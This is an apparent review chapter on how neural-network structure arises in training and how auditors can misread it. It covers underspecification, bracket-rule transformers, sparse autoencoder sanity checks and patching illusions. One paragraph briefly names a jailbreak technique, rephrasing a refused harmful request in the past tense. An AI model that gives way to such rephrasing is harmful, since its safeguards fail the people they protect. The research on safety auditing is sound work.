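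These results make it unlikely that grammatical attention is a mere by-product. Studying training supported the ordinary interpretation after comparing finished models had cast doubt on it. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the structure, because penalizing attention between linked words may also disrupt other uses of that attention. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have changed something closely associated with the structure. The penalty also stayed on to the end in the fully suppressed models, so their results don't establish whether the structure is needed only for learning grammar or also for using it afterward.

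The decisive evidence came from new training runs with a changed objective. Records of one ordinary run would have shown only the order of events. Such evidence is hard to get for large models, because few people can afford to retrain one to test a single structure.

### Features that persist

Records of existing training runs can still help an auditor if a feature's past predicts its importance. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, examined this in two small Pythia language models, which have published copies from throughout training. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features of which only a few are active at once, on copies from seven points in each model's training. They then matched features across copies if they responded to the same tokens.

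About 50 features in each model were present at most of the later checkpoints. Most had appeared by step 1,000 of 143,000, and about a third were already weakly active in the random starting weights. Stecher and colleagues disabled these persistent features together in the finished model. For comparison, they disabled similar numbers of less persistent features from the same layers and the same level of a hierarchy from broad to narrow features. They also disabled a group of narrow features. The table gives the resulting rise in loss, with 95% intervals. The smaller model's ordinary loss was about 2.9.

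| Features disabled | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, persistent features clearly mattered more than less persistent ones, and repeats with other random seeds showed the same difference. In the smaller model, the intervals overlapped. Disabling features one at a time showed no difference between levels of the hierarchy, so an auditor using that common method would have missed the pattern. The result fits the partial-description argument, because a feature's past gave information about its importance that its position in the finished model didn't.

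A feature's prominence in the network's activity could also explain this result. Separately trained autoencoders are more likely to keep finding prominent features, and removing them may hurt the network's performance. Persistence would then partly be a proxy for prominence, which an auditor could measure in the finished model. Training several autoencoders on the finished model alone would help to separate the two explanations.

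The persistent features also weren't the ones a safety auditor would most want to understand. In the smaller model, nearly all the damage came from disabling 19 hard-to-interpret features, many of which responded to things like garbled characters and text fragments. Disabling the other 32, which had clearer meanings, had no measurable effect. Stecher and colleagues studied only four layers of each model and describe their evidence as correlational, so it doesn't show that early formation made the features important.

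### Whether safety work can wait

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that the whole field should give more attention to how training produces behavior. The title borrows a film production phrase for leaving a problem on set and correcting it in editing. OpenAI did something similar when its image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts such as "CEO". The company quietly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's underlying bias in place.

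Some researchers want to be able to predict a model's properties from its training setup, intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Developers can already predict a model's loss fairly well from its size and computing budget, but predictions of other properties are less reliable. For example, partly trained copies of a model are a better guide than smaller, fully trained models to which texts it will have memorized by the end of training, but researchers still can't use them to identify the particular texts reliably.

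Biderman and colleagues answer four objections to developing a theory of training. The first is that engineering works well enough without theory, but they reply that success at one scale is a poor guide to the next. The second and third are that networks are too complex or too random for such a theory. They point out that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes, and that a partial theory can still be useful. The fourth, a newer objection, is that AI systems should do the research themselves, whether or not people can follow it. Biderman and colleagues worry that this would produce better models faster without making their failures easier to foresee.

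The objection most relevant to safety is that companies are deploying models now, so people trying to prevent harm can't wait for a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary and say a science of training would supplement them. They also blame reliance on such fixes for recurring failures, including jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. For example, some models refuse a harmful request but comply when a user rephrases it in the past tense.

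Such cases show that the fixes are brittle, but they don't show that changes earlier in training would hold up better. Biderman and colleagues themselves say that progress toward a science of training is uneven and has barely begun in some areas. An auditor with a deadline has good reason to spend most of the available time testing the finished model.

Auditors can use training records without a complete theory. If a developer has kept copies of the model from throughout a training run, an auditor can repeat an existing analysis on several of them and check whether a structure appeared along with the behavior it supposedly explains. The larger obstacle for outsiders is access. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that open up a model's internals rarely release copies from during training, and that outsiders get to see more than one training run of a large model even less often.

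## Whether incidental structure behaves unpredictably on new inputs

People who think a structure's origin matters expect incidental structure to behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those in training. Experiments on small networks confirm that networks with the same training score can behave very differently on new inputs. The experiments are weaker evidence that incidental structure is the cause, because structure that training selected can vary between random seeds in the same way.

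### Many networks fit the same data

A learning problem is underspecified if its training data don't single out one solution. In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen reported that copies of BERT with similar test scores generalized very differently, and D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification a challenge to the credibility of modern machine learning.

A model with two weights is enough to show how incidental structure can behave unpredictably on new inputs. The output is *a* · *x*₁ + *b* · *x*₂, and the right answer is *x*₁. In the training data *x*₂ always equals *x*₁, so the output is (*a* + *b*) · *x*₁, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. The loss has the same slope for both weights, so gradient descent always changes them by equal amounts, and the difference between them stays at its random initial value.

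Suppose one seed starts the weights at 0.1 and −0.1, and training moves them to 0.6 and 0.4. Another seed starts them at −0.3 and 0.3, and training moves them to 0.2 and 0.8. Neither model makes any errors in training. On a new input with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the right answer is 1, but the first model outputs 0.6 and the second outputs 0.2. Testing on more data like the training data would never reveal this difference.

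Both weights are selected structure, because increasing each one lowered the loss. Only the split between them is due to chance. Weight decay would remove this chance variation by shrinking the difference until both weights were close to 0.5. The output on the new input would then be about 0.5 whatever the seed, which is predictable but still wrong.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) concludes that testing can't provide enough assurance for widely deployed AI systems, because networks that perform equally well on tests can behave differently on new inputs, a problem called underspecification. It argues that these networks generalize differently because they compute their answers differently, so anyone concerned with how they behave in new situations has to study their internal structure too.

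### A shortcut that shows only on unfamiliar strings

The bracket experiment by Li and colleagues, the source of the likely vestigial circuit described earlier, uses two rules that agree on all the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string "(())" passes both rules and "(()" fails both. The string "())(" passes only the counting rule, and the training data contained no such strings.

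Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one to three layers to label strings of up to 40 brackets. The models also differed in their number of attention heads, weight decay, starting weights and data order. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule.

Of the 270 models, 66 accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Many of the rest fell in between. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order often moved a model's score on the new strings by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

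Another 18 models judged the new strings by their first symbol, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. The table shows what each rule does.

| Rule | Familiar valid strings | Familiar invalid strings | New strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Accepts all | Rejects all | Accepts all |
| Nesting | Accepts all | Rejects all | Rejects all |
| First symbol | Accepts all | Rejects about half | Rejects about 55% |

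A model that used the first-symbol shortcut on familiar strings would be right only about 75% of the time, since half of those strings were invalid. These 18 models were right at least 99% of the time. They must therefore contain another mechanism that handles familiar strings, but the shortcut overrides it on new ones.

All 18 were one-layer models trained without weight decay, and they made up 60% of that group. All 60 of the one-layer models trained with weight decay ended up counting. Many one-layer models that ended up counting also seemed to classify new strings by the first symbol for a time. Li and colleagues infer that this shortcut is a vestigial circuit that the models learned to suppress only on familiar strings.

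That origin is a conjecture based on indirect evidence. The researchers could check individual answers only at five saved points in each run. Between those points, they inferred the shortcut from scores close to 55%, which another rule might also produce. But the behavior is well established. An auditor who tested one of these models only on familiar strings would have found nothing wrong with it.

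Still, the 18 models gave nearly identical answers on individual new strings, so someone who knew about the shortcut could have predicted almost all of those answers. The new behavior would have surprised an auditor because it didn't show in the models' answers on familiar strings.

### Attention heads that predict a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues also tried to predict, from a model's activity on familiar strings alone, which rule it would follow. They looked at how each attention head spread its attention over the brackets when the model reached the end of a string. Some heads separated violations, the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, from all other positions. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

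Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings, in line with the nesting rule. The method missed about a third of the models that did so. Li and colleagues then made predictions for models they had left out of the analysis. They measured how often predictions from each source of information ranked a model that followed the nesting rule above one that didn't, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

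| Information used | Models with familiar training settings | Models with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 85% | 73% |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 95% | 54% |

The settings were the better predictor as long as the researchers had already seen other models trained with them. An auditor can read depth and width off the finished network, but weight decay is part of how it was trained. The result is therefore some evidence that training records help predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs, although the records were nearly useless without comparable models to learn from.

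The researchers next tested whether the heads cause the behavior they predict. They made every head attend equally to the earlier positions, which removes any attention pattern. The effect depended on which of two types of hierarchical head a model had. Violation-detecting heads attend to the violations. Sign-matching heads attend to the violations if the string ends on one, and to the remaining positions otherwise.

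After the ablation, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less, as expected if those heads helped to apply it, while models with sign-matching heads followed it more. Sign-matching heads therefore indicate that a model follows the nesting rule, even though they make it follow the rule less. Two other ways of ablating the heads gave the same result.

Li and colleagues found this pattern when they sorted heads by their behavior on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on new ones. When they instead sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. An auditor without the new strings couldn't have identified the heads that suppressed the rule.

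The origin of the sign-matching heads is also conjecture. Li and colleagues reject the idea that the heads are vestigial because weight decay made them more common. They suggest that the heads are either by-products of learning the nesting rule or mechanisms that malfunction on new strings. By-products would be incidental, but training could have selected a mechanism that later malfunctions. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and the effect on the model's answers is the same either way.

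The ablations also show that tests on familiar inputs can reveal little about behavior on new ones. Flattening all the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on new strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

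A second experiment, with a less dramatic result, trained 79 larger transformers of about 19 million parameters each to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules give the same answer on the training sentences.

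Models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences were again more likely to follow the correct rule on new ones, and 76% of them mostly did. But ablating these heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average and had no effect on familiar ones. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversed effect in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist and say it isn't a general result.

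### Causal features in a larger model

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) concluded that causal tests are a better guide to new inputs than the bracket experiments might suggest. They wanted to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, would answer a given question correctly.

In one task, Huang and colleagues had a model judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds. To solve this properly, the model has to work out whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. To find the part of the model's activity that carries one of these intermediate results, they copied candidate parts from one question into another and kept the part that changed the answer as the proposed solution requires.

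They then used this part to predict whether the model would answer new questions correctly, a method they call counterfactual simulation. They take the intermediate result the model computes on a new question and insert it into many familiar questions the model is known to answer correctly. If the answers change as they should, the model has probably computed the intermediate result properly, and they predict that it will get the new question right.

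For comparison, they used the model's confidence in its own answer and probes trained on activity that plays no causal role in the solution. They changed the questions in ways that shouldn't affect the answers but did lower the model's accuracy. The table gives results for five of the ten changes. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. For confidence and simulation, the table shows the better-scoring version of each method.

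| Task and change | Model's confidence | Non-causal probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Supplying the right name, different language | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

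Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten cases. Some of its advantage comes from the method itself rather than from the causal features. An ordinary probe trained on those features scored 0.96 on familiar price questions, but its score fell to 0.69 when the currency format changed, only slightly above the best confidence score. Knowing where the model computes something was most useful when the researchers also tested whether the result still worked.

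Some features with strong causal effects were weak predictors. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these features easily whether or not it answers correctly. The approach also requires a good idea of how the model solves the task, which an auditor of a large system often won't have. On the multiple-choice exam, where the researchers understood little beyond the question format, simulation did no better than confidence on familiar questions.

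The two studies address different questions, so their results are compatible. Li and colleagues compared many models and used each model's activity on familiar inputs to forecast which rule it would follow on new strings. Huang and colleagues studied a single model and used its activity on each new question to predict whether its answer was right. Their method can flag a likely error while the model is running, but it doesn't forecast behavior on untried inputs.

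The studies also used different kinds of new inputs. Two rules that gave the same answers on the training data give different answers on the new bracket strings, whereas changing the currency format doesn't change the task. A mechanism that causes correct answers on familiar questions is more likely to remain relevant when only the format changes. Neither study established where its features came from, so neither directly compares incidental structure with selected structure.

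### The same picture from two networks

A more visual experiment, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), compares two networks with the same outputs but very different histories. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was produced by a small network that receives the coordinates of a point and returns its color. Visitors chose pictures they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them to produce the next generation. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

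Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network to a standard layered form that computes the same thing. They then gave a second network the same architecture, started it from random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce pictures that look identical. Because the inputs are points in the picture, they could also draw the activity of every neuron as an image.

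In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons form an irregular patchwork that doesn't become symmetric until the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, because the network handles one regularity, such as the matching halves of the face, through several disconnected mechanisms (fractured), and things that should be independent affect one another (entangled).

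They then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. The researchers chose the best examples from each network but also published the full set. Changing many weights at once in random directions gave similar results, so the contrast doesn't depend on changing weights one at a time.

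These sweeps changed the weights but not the inputs. The picture shows each network's output at every point, so there were no new inputs on which the two networks could disagree. The experiment is therefore evidence about what happens when someone modifies a network, for example by training it further. It doesn't show that a fractured network with fixed weights will fail on unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that such failures will occur where training data are sparse.

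Their examples from language models are suggestive at best. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but its answers alone can't show whether it has acquired a single method for adding things up or has separate methods that all work.

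It is also hard to call the trained network's patchwork entirely incidental. Training selected it because it produces the right picture, but a tidy network would have done equally well, so the training score doesn't explain why the network is a patchwork. Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains it. In the evolved skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before the skull did, and later generations built on that symmetry. They also cite an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who set Picbreeder images as fixed targets for the same kind of evolutionary algorithm. The resulting networks were much larger than the originals, so open-ended exploration may matter more than evolution itself.

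In a follow-up study, *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent can produce more regular structure if the loss rewards it. They added a small second network to compress the main network's activity and penalized the main network when the compression failed. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetric neurons than an ordinary network. The improvement didn't appear with every random seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's body slightly worse.

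Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether the penalty affects generalization. They trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97 and measured how many training steps they needed to solve 99% of the other half. With weight decay alone, the median over eight seeds was 98,000 steps. Adding the most effective version of the penalty reduced it to 8,000.

This is better evidence that regular structure helps than the pictures are, but it has two gaps. The held-out problems came from the same source as the training problems, and the ordinary models eventually solved them too, so the penalty changed how soon the models generalized. Some versions also worked when the compressing network was random and never trained, with a speedup of about threefold in one case, so part of the benefit may come from just limiting how varied the activity can be.

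### When a simpler solution wins

The first-symbol shortcut was regular even though the training score didn't favor using it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks, to explain how a simple solution can beat a more accurate one. This gives one reason why structure can be systematic without being the most accurate option.

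The theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to each region of possible weights after seeing *n* examples. A region gets more probability if its weights fit the data well and if many nearby settings of the weights fit almost equally well. For a region around a solution *u*, the cost is approximately

*n* · ℓ(*u*) + *λ*(*u*) · log *n*

Here ℓ(*u*) is the average loss, and *λ*(*u*), the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. (This *λ* is different from the earlier one, which was the strength of weight decay.) Simple solutions have a low *λ* because their weights can vary more without raising the loss. The learner favors the region where the formula gives a lower value.

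Compare a simple solution with a more accurate but more complex one. Let Δℓ be the extra loss of the simple solution and Δ*λ* its advantage in complexity. Subtracting one cost from the other shows that the learner prefers the simple solution as long as

*n* · Δℓ < Δ*λ* · log *n*

The left side grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the right side grows much more slowly. Suppose the extra loss is 0.001 and the complexity advantage is 5.

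| Examples, *n* | Cost of extra loss, 0.001 · *n* | Complexity advantage, 5 · log *n* | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 46.1 | Simple |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | About even |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 57.6 | Accurate |

Below about 54,500 examples, the learner tends to settle on the less accurate solution. Lower loss can't explain this, so in that respect the solution's presence is incidental. But it isn't random, because the same data and architecture would tend to produce the same solution each time.

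If the two solutions fit the training data equally well, Δℓ is zero and the preference never flips. More data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simpler one. The counting and nesting rules are an example, which explains why a larger dataset of the same kind needn't help with underspecification. But which rule is simpler can depend on the network. In the bracket experiments, weight decay pushed models with one or three layers toward counting and models with two layers toward nesting.

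The formula applies to a Bayesian learner, and gradient descent may behave differently. It also omits smaller terms that could matter when the two sides are close. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers approached a simpler solution before moving to a more complex one, as the theory would suggest if training steps act like additional examples. The simpler solution generalized, while the complex one memorized the training tasks. So a preference for simplicity can produce good behavior on new inputs as well as bad.

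### How far the training inputs constrained a structure

These results suggest that a structure's reliability on new inputs may depend on how tightly the training inputs constrained it, whatever its origin. In the two-weight example, training fixed the sum of the weights but left their difference free. Both weights were selected, yet the model was still unreliable wherever the difference mattered. Selected goals can also fail on new inputs. Conversely, Zhong and Andreas froze random interiors inside their transformers. Those interiors were accidental, but the models worked reliably on problems like those used to train the surrounding layers.

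Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) provide a more direct test in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, because they changed the training data and kept the architecture fixed. They used the same task of turning statements into questions, and the questions in the training data never distinguished the correct rule from the simpler one. The models also had to copy some statements word for word, and the researchers varied which statements those were. They trained 50 models with different random seeds on each version of the data.

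Every model was perfect on familiar questions. When the copied statements never had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", none of the 50 models learned the correct rule, but most models learned it when all the copied statements had such a clause. The copied statements contained no questions, so they affected the choice of rule only indirectly, through what the model had to learn about sentence structure to predict them.

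The variety of the copied statements determined whether the seeds agreed. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct grammatical structures among the statements that had such a clause:

- With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models didn't learn a general rule. They applied the correct rule to sentence structures they had seen and failed on others.
- With roughly five to 20 structures, accuracy on new questions swung up and down during training, and different seeds gave different results.
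- With at least 50 structures, the models reliably settled on the correct rule.

This supports the idea that constraint matters. In every case, gradient descent found the model's rule while lowering the loss on questions, but the rule's reliability on new questions varied with the data. When the data mixed statements that favored different rules, some seeds settled on one rule, some on the other, and some never settled.

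The same experiments show that constraint can make behavior predictable without making it correct. When 99% of the copied statements favored the simpler rule and the remaining 1% were varied enough, the models reliably settled on the simpler rule and gave the same wrong answers to new questions. An auditor who compared models trained from several seeds and found no disagreement would have learned that the behavior was repeatable, but not whether it was safe.

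Constraint from the training data is also only a partial explanation. The bracket strings left the choice between counting and nesting equally open for LSTMs and transformers, yet none of Li and colleagues' LSTMs learned to count, and all of them rejected more than 60% of the new strings. The architecture favored one answer even though the data fit both. The 18 first-symbol models also agreed with one another on strings not covered in training. When the data don't determine the answer, a network's built-in biases may produce the same behavior every time, or the behavior may vary by chance from seed to seed.

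Sheppard and colleagues suggest a version of the constraint idea for large language models, in which models form regular representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones of topics with little. As evidence of regular representations, they cite orderly structures that other researchers have found in language models for counting, colors and the days of the week. As evidence of fractured ones, they cite Dong and colleagues (2026), who found that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that didn't affect its meaning. Neither finding compares topics with different amounts of data, so the proposal remains untested.

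A proper test would vary a structure's origin separately from how much training constrains it, which none of these experiments does. Researchers could place random circuits in some networks and let training produce similar circuits in others, then train both groups further on data that either does or doesn't penalize the circuits for misbehaving on a certain kind of input. If only constraint matters, the two groups should do about equally well on that kind of input whenever the further training covered it. If origin also matters, the random circuits should still be less reliable.

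An auditor can ask of any structure which training inputs would have raised the loss if the structure had behaved differently. For the first-symbol shortcut, strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting would have done so, but the training data had none. Training records help answer this question because they show what the data covered, even when they don't reveal how the structure arose.

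## Whether incidental structure misleads people who inspect networks

An auditor can misread a network even on familiar inputs. A pattern that training never produced can look meaningful, and another can look important only because it used to be. The causal tests meant to check these readings can also give misleading results. People who think a structure's origin matters blame these errors on incidental structure. The experiments support them in some cases, but in others, structure that training selected for would have led to the same mistake.

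### Readable features in untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check by hand, so researchers score them automatically. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation of what activates it. It then reads passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks match the feature's real activity. A high score means the explanation predicts where the feature is active.

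Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this procedure on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with four variants:

- the model at its random starting weights
- a model with random weights of the same average and spread as the trained ones
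- the same, but keeping the trained weights that turn tokens into numbers and back
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers for every token, so that a repeated word never looked the same twice

Researchers trained autoencoders on each version and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

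Random networks can do this well because they still turn the same word into similar activity each time. An autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and a one-word feature is easy to explain. For example, one feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "trainers". The automatic explanation began by describing people who train others, but one of the passages that activated the feature most was about running shoes.

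Heap and colleagues did distinguish the trained network from the random ones with one simple measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features were active on only one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained network, the spread grew in later layers, and some features were active on many different tokens and still easy to explain. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders find learned features in trained networks, but they argue that a high average score isn't evidence that this has happened.

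Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They froze either the directions that represent the features or the patterns that activate them, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start. The table compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders.

| Measure | Fully trained | Random baselines |
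|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activity explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted edit to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of the success of the baseline with movable directions may come from learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction within that limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to its start.

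A second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues avoids this problem because they knew which features the autoencoders should find. They built artificial activity out of 3,200 features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on it. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all common ones, which is a problem for an auditor, who may be looking for something the network rarely does.

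The random transformers show that purely incidental structure can get high interpretability scores. But the score only measures how well an explanation predicts a feature's activity. A selected feature that responds to a single word would score highly for the same reason, and an auditor could overrate it too.

### Different features from the same network

If autoencoders found the features a network uses, two trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the autoencoder's random seed. They counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had a close match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both in what activates the feature and in what it contributes. For one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared, and for a layer of the much larger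 Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. An auditor with only the second autoencoder would have had no reason to suspect that a feature was missing. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between autoencoders that used an older design or were trained longer, and less between larger ones.

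Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account of the disagreement. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser matching rule and smaller autoencoders. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the unstable features did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Explanations of unstable features also mentioned word fragments more often than explanations of stable ones did (39% against 11%).

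The unstable features of one run, taken together, covered nearly the same region of activity as those of another. Suppose a network represents something with two numbers, drawn as a point on a plane. The plane is a fact about the network, but any pair of axes will describe it, so autoencoders with different seeds may end up with different pairs.

The network was identical in every run, so its training history can't explain this instability. The incidental structure is in the auditor's tool, an autoencoder, which could split a plane into arbitrary axes just as easily whether training selected the plane or it arose by accident.

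### Neurons that favor one kind of picture

Image classifiers often contain neurons that respond much more strongly to one class of picture, such as dogs, than to others. The obvious conclusion is that the network uses such a neuron to recognize dogs. Researchers measure the preference with a selectivity index:

SI = (*μ*_max − *μ*_rest) / (*μ*_max + *μ*_rest)

Here *μ*_max is the neuron's highest average activity for any one class, and *μ*_rest is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5.

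By 2020, several groups had found that disabling class-selective neurons did little harm. Leavitt and Morcos then trained networks with a loss term that discouraged selectivity. The networks could lose much of their selectivity with little effect on accuracy, and some became more accurate.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines why networks have these neurons by following ResNet-50, a widely used image network, through 90 passes over its training pictures. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. Over the next few passes it fell in the early and middle layers, though never to zero, and stayed high in the last layers.

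When Ranadive and colleagues strongly suppressed selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start, the network was less accurate throughout training. When they began after the first pass through the training data, accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that the selective neurons in these layers are left over from an early phase in which they helped the network learn. They speculate that later layers rely on crude shortcuts from earlier layers during that phase. They studied only one type of network on one image dataset.

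This is the clearest case of incidental structure misleading an auditor. In the early and middle layers of the finished network, disabling the most selective neurons did less damage than disabling random ones. It did more damage in the last layers, where selectivity is still useful, so an auditor who assumed that selective neurons matter more would have been right only there. The auditor could have discovered the mistake by ablating the finished network, but would have needed the training history to explain why the selective neurons were there.

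Ignoring every structure that looks like a leftover would also be a mistake. Suppressing grammatical attention in BERT, for instance, did lasting harm. Selectivity was "unnecessary" for accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it may still matter on altered ones. Ranadive and colleagues describe a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which encouraging selectivity made networks more resistant to changes designed to fool them, while reducing it made them more resistant to natural distortions.

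### Patches that switch on a dormant pathway

Causal tests are supposed to catch errors like these. Huang and colleagues used one such test, activation patching, when they copied parts of a model's activity from one question into another. If a model is completing "The Colosseum is in" and activity copied from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes it answer "Paris", the copied part seems to carry the location. Researchers often copy only the activity along a single direction, which they train to change the answer as desired.

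Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that copying activity along such a direction can change a network's behavior even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. This illusion combines two directions. Activity along the first, called disconnected, differs between the prompts but doesn't affect later parts of the network. Activity along the second, called dormant, would affect later parts if it changed, but it is the same for both prompts. Copying activity along a direction halfway between them uses the difference in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

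A small example makes the arithmetic clear. Let the activity be a pair of numbers, with the disconnected direction first and the dormant one second, and let the output equal the second number. Prompt A produces (4, 0) and prompt B produces (0, 0). Patching A into B along a direction *v* of length 1 gives

*b* + ((*a* − *b*) · *v*) *v*

where *a* and *b* are the activity on the two prompts.

| What is copied from A into B | Resulting activity | Output |
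|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole state | (4, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| The direction (1, −1)/√2 | (2, −2) | −2 |

Copying one direction changes the output, even though copying all the activations has no effect. Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model that had to supply the right name in a sentence. One direction in a feed-forward layer seemed to carry the names' positions, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little to the task. Other researchers dispute that the direction's apparent role is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching, as this copying is called, altogether, because they also found a direction elsewhere in the model that did carry the positions and confirmed it with further tests.

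Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made comparison with the whole state a general check. They proved that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole. In the table, the effects of 2 and −2 add up to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposing effect.

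Training a direction to have a large effect tends to find incidental structure. In one small model that read movie reviews, a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input instead of maximizing the effect. This removed most of the excess, and the pattern held across fourteen models.

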